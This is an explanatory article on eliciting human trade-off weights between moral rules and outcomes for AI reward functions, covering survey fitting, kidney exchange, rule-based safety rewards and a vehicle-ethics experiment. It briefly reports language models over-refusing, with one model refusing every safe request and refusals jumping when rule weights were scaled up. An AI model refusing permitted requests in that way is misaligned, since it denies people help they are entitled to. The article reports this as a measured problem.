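# Eliciting Human Trade-off Weights Between Moral Rules and Outcomes for AI Objectives

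## What are people being asked for when they are asked for a weight?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems score every available action and take the one with the highest score. The score usually combines several considerations. A delivery robot's score, for example, might rise with the parcels it delivers and fall with the energy it uses. Designers can include a moral or legal rule by subtracting a fixed amount, the rule penalty, from the score of any action that breaks the rule. A system with a small penalty will break the rule for a small gain, while one with a very large penalty will almost never break it. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides how the system behaves when the rule and a good outcome conflict.

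One proposal is to derive the size of the penalty from human judgments. Elicitation is any procedure that obtains a person's values or weights from their answers or behaviour. Its standard form in this field is the pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two options and says which is better. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists studies that have used such comparisons to ask whom an automated vehicle should spare, who should have priority for a donated kidney, how to share out food among food banks, and how a language model should respond to a prompt. The questions need not mention weights. Respondents choose between described options, and an analyst infers the coefficients that would account for their choices.

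### The combined score

In its simplest form, the score of an action is

score = (benefit weight × outcome) − (rule penalty × number of violations)

The two coefficients are trade-off weights, which set how much each consideration counts. For example, suppose an ambulance carrying a patient has stopped at a red light. Running the light would save m minutes and commit one violation, so it scores b × m − p, where b is the benefit weight of a minute and p is the penalty. Waiting saves no time and commits no violation, so it scores zero. On this formula, the ambulance should run the light when b × m exceeds p, which means when m exceeds p ÷ b.

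Multiplying both weights by the same positive number, such as ten, doesn't change the choice for any value of m, because it multiplies every score by that number and so cannot reorder them. This is still true if there is a third option, such as a lawful detour that saves one minute. The choice therefore depends only on the ratio p ÷ b. This ratio is the exchange rate, here the number of minutes that offset one violation. The indifference point is the saving at which running and waiting score the same.

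Working systems use the same form with more terms. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, trained chat models at OpenAI on a reward (the number a model is trained to increase) that combined a learned score for helpfulness with a weighted sum of about twenty features of the response, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from 89 separately scored criteria, drawn from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. When they raised only the weight on helpfulness, all three models they trained became both more helpful and more harmful on requests where the more helpful answer was also the less safe one. The weights determine how much helpfulness is traded for safety, which a written principle to be helpful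 and avoid harm can leave open.

A drawback of adding terms up is that each one counts regardless of the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training language models, describes a reward that gave points for a correct answer and points for grounding, and gave the grounding points even when the answer was wrong. The ambulance formula has the same problem. It applies the same penalty p for running a red light at an empty junction at three in the morning as for running one beside a school at the end of the day, and it gives a minute the same value for a broken wrist as for a stopped heart. A designer can add terms for these differences, but then has more weights to find. Whether people weigh rules against outcomes additively at all is a separate empirical question.

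### From percentages to weights

Suppose a survey asks whether the ambulance should run the light. When it saves 4 minutes, half of the respondents approve, and when it saves 6 minutes, 73% do. The logit choice model turns these percentages into weights. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing an option equal the difference between the two options' scores. Odds are the number who approve for each one who does not, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. At 4 minutes the odds are 1 and the log-odds 0. At 6 minutes the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the log-odds 1. Since waiting scores zero, this gives two equations:

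4b − p = 0

6b − p = 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2b = 1. The benefit weight is 0.5 per minute, the penalty is 2, and the exchange rate is 4 minutes per violation. Two percentages are enough here because there are only two unknowns, but real studies vary many features at once and need statistical fitting. The fitted model predicts that 27% would approve of running the light to save 2 minutes and 95% to save 10. It also predicts that 12% would approve if it saved no time, which is hard to believe and shows how little the curve can be trusted outside the range of the questions.

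When the question is which of two options is better, the same model is called the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models from human preferences, points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Giving waiting a score of zero therefore did no harm, because adding 50 to the scores for both waiting and running would have produced the same answers.

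The absolute size of the weights is harder to interpret because it depends on how consistent the answers are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows if each respondent compares the two scores with a random error drawn from a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, whose scale the analyst fixes at one. That value is a convention. The econometrics text *Static Discrete Choice Models* explains that multiplying everything, errors included, by a positive number leaves choice probabilities unchanged, so the scale cannot be estimated from the data. If a second group of respondents had the same four-minute threshold but answered more carelessly, with errors twice as large, only 62% of them would approve at 6 minutes. The log-odds would be 0.5, and the fitted weights would be 0.25 per minute and 1 for the penalty. The exchange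 rate would still be 4, but the penalty would be half as large even though the second group objects to running red lights just as much.

Even the exchange rate is ambiguous. The same two percentages would arise if respondents made no errors but had different thresholds, with a median of 4 minutes and the middle half of the population between roughly 2 and 6. Four minutes would then be a midpoint between people who disagree, and many of them would reject it. Flanigan and Si raise a further possibility, that a respondent has no settled answer. In their example, a runaway trolley will hit either the respondent's mother or a thousand strangers. Someone with strong reasons on both sides may pick arbitrarily if the survey requires a choice, and Bradley-Terry, which reduces all the evidence to a single score difference, treats the result as noise. Much of a 50–50 split at 4 minutes could come from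 this kind of conflict. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask the same people more than once or let them report that they cannot decide.

### Why ask people at all?

Many engineers simply pick a penalty. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning (training by reward) to driving, and wrote to the researchers behind some of them. All eight teams that described how they arrived at their reward had written down a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A later study, *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024), gave a weight of 1 to anticipated risk and a weight of 100 to both breaking the speed limit and colliding, on the grounds that large weights would prevent violations. That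 justifies a large weight, but not the choice of 100 over 50 or 5,000.

Tuning the penalty by trial and error fits it to one learning algorithm and one set of roads, and can hide what the penalty implies. Knox and colleagues used indifference points to reveal this. They compared three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that never leaves the parking space and one that crashes halfway. Any reward function that ranks them in that order makes some risk of crashing acceptable, and the indifference point is the risk at which setting out and staying parked score the same on average. Suppose arriving scores 1, staying parked 0 and crashing −9. The car should then set out as long as it arrives at least nine times in ten. For a 10-kilometre journey, that allows one collision every 95 kilometres, which is appalling driving even though the penalty seems severe at nine times the value of a completed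 trip.

The published rewards did badly on this check. Of the nine that Knox and colleagues could evaluate, seven scored the crash above staying parked. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. These were research rewards (one came from a racing video game), and a lenient penalty can be practical because a system penalized heavily for every collision early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start the penalty low and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That presupposes a true value, which regulation does not provide, at least for driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no safety standard that defines safety in a way a designer could put into a reward function.

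How many minutes an ambulance must save to justify running a red light depends on what its community will tolerate. Skill with learning algorithms gives nobody special insight into that, which is a reason to ask people. Knox and colleagues note that people find it difficult to score whole courses of action in a way that is consistent with utility theory, but sometimes find it easy to say that one is better than another. Respondents are therefore asked to choose between courses of action, and the analyst calculates the weights from their choices.

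The indifference point also distinguishes a penalty from an absolute rule. With any finite penalty, some number of minutes justifies running the light. An absolute rule has no such number, so it violates the continuity axiom of utility theory, which Knox and colleagues' calculation relies on. A designer who wants an absolute rule has to remove the forbidden actions before scoring begins.

Survey answers are stated preferences, and they can differ from what people do. Before the San Francisco area opened its BART rail system, 15% of survey respondents said they would use it. The economist Daniel McFadden predicted 6%, and 6% did. The econometrics text *Estimating Demand* recounts this case when it introduces revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from the choices they make. The case suggests that behaviour is a better guide than surveys that ask people to forecast their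 own conduct, but the ambulance survey asks what ought to happen. A driver's record reflects other motives as well as her view of the rule. She may run lights more often than she thinks right because her shift is ending, or less often because she fears a disciplinary hearing.

Records of behaviour have another limit. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rewards inferred from behaviour alone may identify the best course of action without showing how the others compare. If every driver in a log waited, and no wait was longer than three minutes, the log shows only that the exchange rate is above three minutes. A survey can include longer waits, such as six or twenty minutes.

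### From minutes to a learned score

The survey has produced a rate of 4 minutes per violation, but an AI system may have no variable for minutes. Often it has a learned moral score instead, which is a trained model's numerical prediction of how good or acceptable people would find an action. The penalty has to be subtracted from this score, which has no natural unit.

Copying the fitted penalty of 2 straight to the learned model's scale does not work, even if that model is also of the Bradley-Terry type and both numbers are in log-odds. The size of a log-odds unit depends on the noise in the answers behind it, as the careless respondents above show, and the model was trained on different people's answers to different questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly cautions that a single Bradley-Terry reward score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that reading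 it as a probability requires a separate calibration step.

What can cross over is the indifference point. Respondents were evenly split between waiting and running the light to save 4 minutes, so the engineer looks for the penalty that makes the system's total scores for those two actions equal:

rule penalty = learned score of running the light to save 4 minutes − learned score of waiting

Suppose the model gives waiting a score of 1.0, adds 0.3 for each minute saved and ignores red lights. Running the light to save four minutes then scores 2.2, and the penalty should be 1.2. If a retrained model spreads its scores ten times as widely, the penalty should be 12. An engineer who had copied the 2 as the penalty would have required a saving of almost seven minutes per violation in the first model and forty seconds in the second.

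The model may also already penalize running a red light, since it learned from people who dislike that. If it takes off 0.5, running the light scores 1.7 and the correct additional penalty drops from 1.2 to 0.7. Subtracting the full 1.2 would penalize the same violation twice. Knox and colleagues list this kind of redundancy among the warning signs in a reward. The conversion from minutes to score may also vary between cases. Where the model adds only 0.1 for each minute saved, perhaps because the patient is in no danger, running the light must save twelve minutes to offset a penalty of 1.2. The engineer has to check the penalty across many cases and may find that no single penalty reproduces the rate that people gave.

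Mu and colleagues' experiments show how much it matters that rule weights match the scale of the learned helpfulness score. In one experiment they set the weights by hand, giving 1 to an ideal response, −1 to one with disallowed content and values in between to three intermediate grades. They then multiplied all five weights by ten, which kept the rules' importance relative to one another but made them ten times as important relative to the helpfulness score. The share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%. For their main results they fitted the weights to their helpfulness model, so that the total score ranked responses in the order a written policy required, with a margin of at least one point. The same procedure could take its ordering from the ambulance survey, which ranked running the light above waiting at 6 minutes and below it at 2. The engineer would have to repeat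 the fit for each new helpfulness model.

Putting both quantities on a common statistical scale looks like a shortcut, and it addresses a real problem. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that when the researchers added two rewards with different numerical ranges, one dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) reviews the usual remedies and their defects. Ranking the options discards the size of the differences, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 is sensitive to outliers, and dividing by the standard deviation relies on statistics that may not hold for new data.

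That last defect is serious for a rule penalty. In a batch where half of the candidate actions break the rule, the number of violations per action has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a batch where one in a hundred does, it is about 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty for a violation five times as large in the second batch, only because violations are rarer there. Gaebler and colleagues used standard deviations of the reward as the unit for some of their adjustments, which is reasonable when a developer is adjusting a weight to see what happens, but it would not preserve a rate that people had stated in minutes.

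Even if an engineer does the conversion correctly, the resulting weight can still be unreliable. The first test of an elicited weight is stability, which means that the same people give the same rate when asked again. If respondents who accept four minutes in March insist on nine in June, with no new information in between, the survey has recorded a passing response. The second test is whether the rate transfers to other contexts. A rate elicited for ambulances at junctions might not hold for fire engines, or for a hospital system that must decide whether to break a confidentiality rule. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe human values as sensitive to context and evolving, so neither stability nor transfer can be assumed.

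A rate passes the remaining test, legitimacy, if the people who live with the system have reason to accept it, given who answered and how their answers were combined. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and do not address how to design it. Gaebler and colleagues say that preference data cannot settle whose values a model should reflect. Pedestrians at the junction may want a higher rate than patients in the ambulance, and the logit model will fit either group's answers equally well.

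## How are weights estimated from pairwise comparisons?

The ambulance survey had one outcome and one rule. Most moral choices involve more considerations, and researchers have repeatedly used kidney donation to study such choices. Someone who needs a kidney may have a willing but medically incompatible relative. A kidney exchange finds groups of these patient-donor pairs who can swap, so that each donor gives to a patient in another pair. In the United States, the United Kingdom and several other countries, an algorithm works out the swaps. It often has to leave patients out, and a committee typically decides whom it should favour. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried estimating those priorities from the public's choices, and went through most of the steps that such a study needs.

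### From features to choices

Researchers first have to choose which features to include in the descriptions, because they can't estimate a weight for a feature respondents never saw. Freedman and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Eighty thought age ought to count, 53 named behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, and 44 named health problems unrelated to kidney disease. The researchers kept these three and dropped the rest, including dependents, which came fourth with 18. The counts partly reflect how the question was asked, because the instructions mentioned age as an example and people listed only what occurred to them. Only nine thought of criminal record, for example, but Freedman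 and colleagues acknowledge that 30 might have endorsed it if asked directly.

The researchers then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney. Half saw every pair with the positions on the screen reversed, in case people favour whichever patient comes first. The average respondent finished in seven minutes, or about fifteen seconds per choice.

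With more features, nobody can answer every possible pair, and some pairs are more useful than others. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a question from a later kidney survey. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Both would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, so the answer can't be used to estimate the weight of a year of life. It gives some information about the other three features but can't separate their weights, since someone who picks A may care about the dependents, the wait or both. Separating those two requires other pairs, in which the patient with more dependents has waited less time.

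### Fitting the coefficients

The analyst now fits one coefficient per feature, using the same logit model as in the ambulance survey. A patient's score is the sum of the coefficients for that patient's features, and software searches for the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable.

Freedman and colleagues wrote the Bradley-Terry model as a ratio. Each profile i has a positive value pᵢ, and it beats profile j with probability pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ). The score is the logarithm of p. They fitted the model to the 8,092 choices twice, once with a free value for each profile and once with values built up from the three attributes. The top profile has a value of 1 in both fits.

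| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | Free value | Value from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | yes | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70 | rare | no | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70 | frequent | yes | 0.003 | 0.003 |

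(The original table seems to print the last column in a different order from its rows. The values multiply out as the model requires only when matched to the profiles as they are here.)

In the last column, being 70 multiplies a patient's value by 0.089, frequent drinking multiplies it by 0.132, and cancer multiplies it by 0.291. The coefficients are the logarithms of these numbers, −2.4, −2.0 and −1.2. Age therefore counts about twice as much as cancer, and drinking about 1.6 times as much as cancer. Drinking and cancer together outweigh age, so the model predicts that 70% of respondents would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had cancer.

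Drinking is the closest thing in this survey to breaking a rule, since a patient could in principle have avoided it. We can't tell from this survey how many years of age a given amount of drinking offsets, because respondents saw only two ages, 30 and 70. Five drinks a day would offset about 33 years if every year between those ages counted equally, but the data would look the same if the whole effect of age came after 65. Estimating an exchange rate per year would require intermediate ages, just as the ambulance survey required several different savings in minutes.

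### Testing on new choices

A model with enough coefficients will fit the choices used to estimate it, so the analyst tests it on choices left out of the estimation. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, ran this test on existing answers from 132 people, who had each made 40 choices between patients described by age, drinking and dependents. They trained models on the first 30 choices from each person and predicted the last 10. A decision tree, which applies a series of if-then questions, predicted 78% of them correctly, and a small neural network predicted 77%. Neither model is an additive score, but the same test works for one. When respondents could also choose to flip a coin, accuracy fell to 64% for the tree and 67% for the network.

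No model can predict every answer correctly if respondents contradict themselves, as kidney studies with repeated sessions show they do. More seriously, a model can predict well with the wrong weights. If nearly all the older patients in a survey had also waited longer, a model could put the weight on age or on waiting time and predict almost the same answers. Keswani and colleagues used simulated respondents, so they could measure both the share of 1,000 new choices that a model predicted correctly and the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. With real people, researchers can measure only the first.

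### What the kidney weights decided

The last step is to put the coefficients into the system. Freedman and colleagues used an algorithm that first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total of profile values from those that achieve this number. The weights only break ties, so they can never reduce the number of transplants. If one pair could join either a three-way swap or a two-way swap, the algorithm takes the three-way swap, whoever the patients are.

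The researchers restricted the weights in this way because they had not asked respondents to choose between different numbers of patients. Without the restriction, a 30-year-old in the top row would have counted for more than four patients in the second row and more than 360 in the bottom row. A Bradley-Terry value reflects how reliably respondents pick one patient over another. If nearly everyone picks the same patient, the ratio between the two values becomes very large, even if they all consider the difference slight. Freedman and colleagues make this point about the top two rows, saying that the ratio does not show that one life is four times as important as the other.

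The public therefore decided who should get a kidney when the number of transplants was fixed. The researchers set an absolute rule that no difference between patients could justify doing fewer transplants. Few people would object to this rule, but because of it the study produced no exchange rate between lives saved and anything else, which is the kind of number a designer needs to set a rule penalty.

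Even within their limited role, the sizes of the weights hardly mattered. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the weights. The algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs either way. Without the weights, it matched all eight profiles at about the same rate, but with them it matched patients in the top row nearly twice as often as those in the bottom row. Almost all of the difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

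The researchers then replaced the estimated values with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The results barely changed, although the two sets of values can lead to different choices. With the estimated values, the patients in the first and last rows have a higher total than those in the second and third (1.003 against 0.339), but with the evenly spaced values their total is lower (1.993 against 1.997). Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulation. The 8,092 choices therefore supplied, in effect, a ranking of eight profiles, and a simple count of how often respondents picked each profile gives the same ranking. A system that subtracts a penalty from a score depends on the size of the penalty, and the kidney simulation provides no evidence that elicited sizes are good enough for that.

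A single set of weights also hides disagreement, since some respondents preferred the 30-year-old who drinks heavily to the one who doesn't. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, refitted the same answers with a model in which the weights vary from person to person along a bell curve. Whenever a new patient-donor pair joins the exchange, the revised algorithm draws a set of weights at random from that curve and uses it to score that donor's possible recipients. Freedman evaluated the matches by each recipient's rank under the drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8. The median across simulations was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with a single set and 4.06 with none. Part of this advantage comes from the measure itself, which uses the same drawn weights that the revised algorithm optimizes for.

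Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not recommend using their numbers in a real exchange. They say a real study would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons, and give respondents expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Picking the next question

Twenty-eight questions covered three attributes with two values each. A survey with ten attributes would need far more, and respondents get tired. Active learning reduces the number of questions by using the answers so far to pick the next question likely to be most informative. Researchers have used it to elicit views on fairness and on how to allocate healthcare.

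Basing each question on the previous answers saves effort. In the ambulance example, suppose a respondent's exchange rate, the smallest saving that would justify running the light, is between 0 and 32 minutes. The first question is about saving 16 minutes, and each later question halves the remaining range, so five answers locate the rate to within a minute. But suppose she first says that 16 minutes would not justify running the light, then thinks it over and settles on 5. The remaining questions are about 24, 20, 18 and 17 minutes. She approves every time, so the procedure places her rate between 16 and 17. An interviewer who picked savings at random would probably have tried one between 5 and 16 and noticed that her answer contradicted her first one.

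Keswani and colleagues tested two active learning methods that can handle many features and some inconsistency in the answers. One fits weights to the answers so far and selects the pair whose scores are closest under those weights. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks all the weights that are still plausible and selects the pair for which they most clearly predict different answers. The researchers compared both methods with random questions on simulated respondents, who answered up to 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features. When a respondent's weights stayed fixed and the answers followed from them, active learning was always more accurate than random questions.

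One set of simulations broke the method's assumptions by having respondents change their minds partway through, for example by dropping every feature except the most important one. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method recovered and overtook random questioning within about ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questioning for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. People might plausibly change their minds early in a survey about moral questions, because many are considering them for the first time.

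Another assumption is that the analyst has chosen the right kind of model. Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who followed if-then rules, gave a feature more weight when another was present, or relied on information the survey left out. Active learning kept some of its advantage when the mismatch with the model was small, but when it was large, both approaches became less accurate and the advantage largely disappeared.

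The effect of noise depended on its source. If respondents had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes when two options were close, the Bayesian method still outperformed the alternatives, even with a lot of noise. If they effectively drew new weights for every question, active learning gave almost no benefit. Someone who has not decided how much a patient's drinking matters may be more like the second kind of respondent.

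These results come from simulations, so they show which kinds of inconsistency would distort the estimates, but not how common they are. Analysts can discard unreliable early answers or give them less weight, but only if they know in advance to expect them. Random questions are safer when analysts don't know how settled respondents' views are.

### Fitting weights to a written policy

The comparisons used to fit the weights don't have to come from a survey. For its Rule Based Rewards, OpenAI took them from a written policy, partly because it was dissatisfied with human raters. When ranking responses to messages about self-harm, some raters had favoured those with an American suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

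The total reward that Mu and colleagues used is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

Here p is the prompt and c is the model's response. R_rm is the learned helpfulness score. Each φ is a numerical feature of the response, usually a separate language model's estimate of the probability that a statement such as "the response is judgmental" is true. Each w is the weight on one feature, and N is the number of features. A negative weight on a feature that marks a violation is a rule penalty.

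To fit the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each prompt. If the policy required a refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones (which might be judgmental or illogical) and one with the forbidden content. The policy ranked them in that order. The weights then had to minimize the hinge loss:

L(w) = average of max(0, 1 + R_tot(p, c_b) − R_tot(p, c_a))

The average covers all pairs of responses to the same prompt that the policy ranks differently. In each pair, c_a is the better response and c_b is the worse one. The loss for a pair is zero if the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Otherwise, the loss is one minus the difference in scores. For example, if the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one scores 1.6, the difference is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6.

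This loss treats penalties differently from a logit model. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3.0 to a response with forbidden content and 1.0 to a polite refusal. Any penalty of at least 3 puts the refusal a full point ahead, so 3 and 30 both bring the loss to zero. Mu and colleagues added a mild pull towards smaller weights, which favours values near 3. The fitted penalty therefore depends on how highly the helpfulness model scored the violations in the generated examples. Similarly, if a panel ruled that an ambulance must never run a red light, an analyst who had tested savings of up to ten minutes might set the penalty just high enough to outweigh ten. That penalty could allow the ambulance to run the light to save eleven minutes, even though the panel had ruled this out.

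The policy settled conflicts between helpfulness and safety by sorting requests into categories, so no one had to specify how much help would offset how much harm. For example, requests for malware are refused, however helpful an answer might be, while requests to classify hateful text are answered.

The method worked well for carrying out a policy. Human evaluators found that the largest model trained with it avoided unsafe content in 97% of cases and needless refusals in 97%. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content in 100% of cases and needless refusals in 85%. An earlier version of that model refused every safe request in the test because too few of its training comparisons included an unnecessary refusal marked as bad. Weights learned from human comparisons evidently depend on which pairs the raters see.

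Later work has tried other ways to weight rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, introduced a method called ENCORE, in which a language model scores each response from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules. The weight of rule k is

w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(−H_j/τ) over all the rules)

H_k is the entropy of the rule's scores, which is high when they spread evenly over many values and low when they cluster on a few. The constant τ, which Li and colleagues set at 2, controls how heavily the formula penalizes high entropy, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Li and colleagues adopted the formula because scores from rules with high entropy were less accurate at predicting which of two responses people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. On the safety section of RewardBench,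 a standard test of reward models, accuracy was 88.5% with the entropy weights and 85.5% with equal weights, though most of the gain came from one of the five tasks.

These weights are only a rough measure of how informative a rule's scores tend to be. A rule that gave every response the same score would have zero entropy and receive the largest possible weight, although it could not tell any two responses apart. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. Their theoretical argument also treats a rule with evenly spread scores as equivalent to random guessing, but such a rule could still rank every pair correctly. Entropy is also unrelated to how bad a violation is. If a language model scores a privacy rule erratically, the rule loses weight, however much people care about privacy. The 2026 experiments by Gaebler and colleagues are more direct, but a developer can learn from them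 only what a weight does, not what it should be.

### Can a language model answer the survey?

Mu and colleagues used language models to grade responses, as did Li and colleagues. If language models could also answer surveys in place of people, elicitation would become very cheap. Dickerson and colleagues asked nine models released in 2024 and 2025 the kidney questions and compared their answers with people's.

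On Freedman and colleagues' eight profiles, all the language models agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two. For the profiles in between, people generally put age ahead of drinking, while many of the language models did the reverse. On a separate set of 14 questions, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each language model's answers. A logit model estimates the size of a weight from how answers divide, so near-unanimous answers would produce weights that are much too large. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other attributes were. The fit then has no finite coefficient for age, because a larger one always matches the answers better, and there is no exchange rate between age and the other attributes.

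Newer models may do better, and training on human answers helps. After Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 human choices, the best predicted 77% of new ones, up from 58%. But this training required the human survey, and the decision tree fitted to the same answers did just as well. The trained models also misjudged which questions people find too hard to decide. More than 60% of their coin flips were on questions where the human respondent had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the respondent had chosen a coin flip.

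## What does a conjoint experiment add, and how should its numbers be read?

The kidney survey described patients by only three attributes, none of which involved breaking a rule. To set a rule penalty, a designer needs options that differ both in how much harm they do and in whether they break a rule. A conjoint experiment, also called a discrete choice experiment, can provide such options. It varies several attributes at once so that analysts can estimate how each affects people's choices.

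Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in the Netherlands, reported in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They wanted to build an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores an automated vehicle's possible actions so that it can choose the best one. They recruited 89 people on a university campus, mostly students aged 18 to 24, and removed two after checks on attention and consistency. The other 87 answered 24 questions each. Legality was one of the six attributes, so the results include an estimate of how bad respondents considered a traffic violation relative to an injury.

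### From attributes to coefficients

Each attribute had four levels. The levels of physical harm were none, minor injury, severe injury and death. The levels of legality were fully legal, a minor infraction (briefly crossing into a bus lane), a moderate one (speeding by 10 to 20 km/h in a residential area) and a severe one (running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road). Every violation had the same excuse, an unexpected obstacle. The other attributes were psychological harm, environmental harm, the victim's age and the victim's responsibility for the danger.

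Six attributes with four levels each allow 4,096 different outcomes and more than eight million pairs. Researchers therefore look for a small set of questions, called choice tasks, that will let them estimate the coefficients as precisely as possible. Gros and colleagues used a D-efficient design, in which researchers supply a rough guess at the coefficients and software searches for the set of tasks that minimizes the determinant of the estimates' predicted covariance matrix. This determinant summarizes the uncertainty in all the coefficients as a single number. A task in which everyone would choose the same option adds almost no information about the coefficients. The final set had 30 tasks, and each participant answered a random 24 of them.

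In each task, participants chose one of two actions by the vehicle or picked "no choice". With three options, the logit choice model becomes the multinomial logit model:

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(Vⱼ) over all the options)

Vᵢ is the score of option i. For an action, it is the sum of the coefficients for its levels, plus a constant for its position in the task. The score of "no choice" is only a constant. With two options, this is the same model as in the ambulance survey.

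Gros and colleagues give a sample task in which both actions cause a minor injury and low distress. The first action harms someone over 80 who was the victim of external factors, such as a push into the road, and involves a minor infraction and major environmental damage. The second harms someone aged 20 to 49 who bears no responsibility, and involves a severe violation and minimal environmental damage. With the published coefficients, the first scores −1.51, the second −1.10 and "no choice" −3.48. The model therefore predicts that 38% would choose the first action, 57% the second and 5% neither. The more serious violation lowers the second action's score by 0.41 relative to the first, but the smaller environmental damage raises it by 0.66.

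A level's coefficient has meaning only in comparison with another level of the same attribute. Adding 5 to all four legality coefficients and subtracting 5 from the constants for both actions would change no prediction. Analysts usually remove this ambiguity by fixing one level, the reference level, at zero. Gros and colleagues call the first level of each attribute the baseline, but they don't always fix it at zero. In one of their two models, "fully legal" has a coefficient of 0.02. The four legality coefficients in that model add up to −2.20, and so do the four for responsibility, the four for age and the four for environmental harm. One would expect these equal sums if the analysts had fixed no level and the software had started every coefficient at zero, whereas people's values alone would be unlikely to produce them. The predictions are unaffected, but a reader has to subtract one level's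 coefficient from another's to find how much weight the model gives a violation.

### What a violation costs

Gros and colleagues divided the tasks into two groups and fitted a model to each. In the 12 critical tasks, both actions caused either severe injury or death. In the 18 non-critical tasks, both caused either a minor injury or no physical harm.

In the critical model, a severe violation scores 1.87 less than a fully legal action. Severe injury has a coefficient of +0.455 and death has one of −0.697, so going from severe injury to death lowers the score by 1.15. The exchange rate is 1.87 ÷ 1.15, or about 1.6. In the non-critical model, a severe violation scores 1.01 less than a legal action, and going from no harm to minor injury lowers the score by 1.12, so the exchange rate is 0.9.

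| Violation | Cost, critical tasks | Relative to the step from severe injury to death | Cost, non-critical tasks | Relative to the step from no harm to minor injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1.71 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 1.24 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Severe | 1.87 | 1.6 | 1.01 | 0.9 |

The figures in the table are best read as penalties for violations by the vehicle, although a few participants may have understood the attribute differently. Gros and colleagues classify legality as a feature of the vehicle's action, even though their definition, whether "the individual's behaviour violated traffic laws", seems to refer to the pedestrian. Their examples are all things that a vehicle does, and their results refer to violations by the vehicle. The signs of the coefficients also support this reading, because a violation made every option less acceptable. Participants were more willing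 to harm people who had caused the danger themselves, so if they had taken the victim to be the lawbreaker, a violation would probably have made an option more acceptable.

### Why 1.6 does not put the law above life

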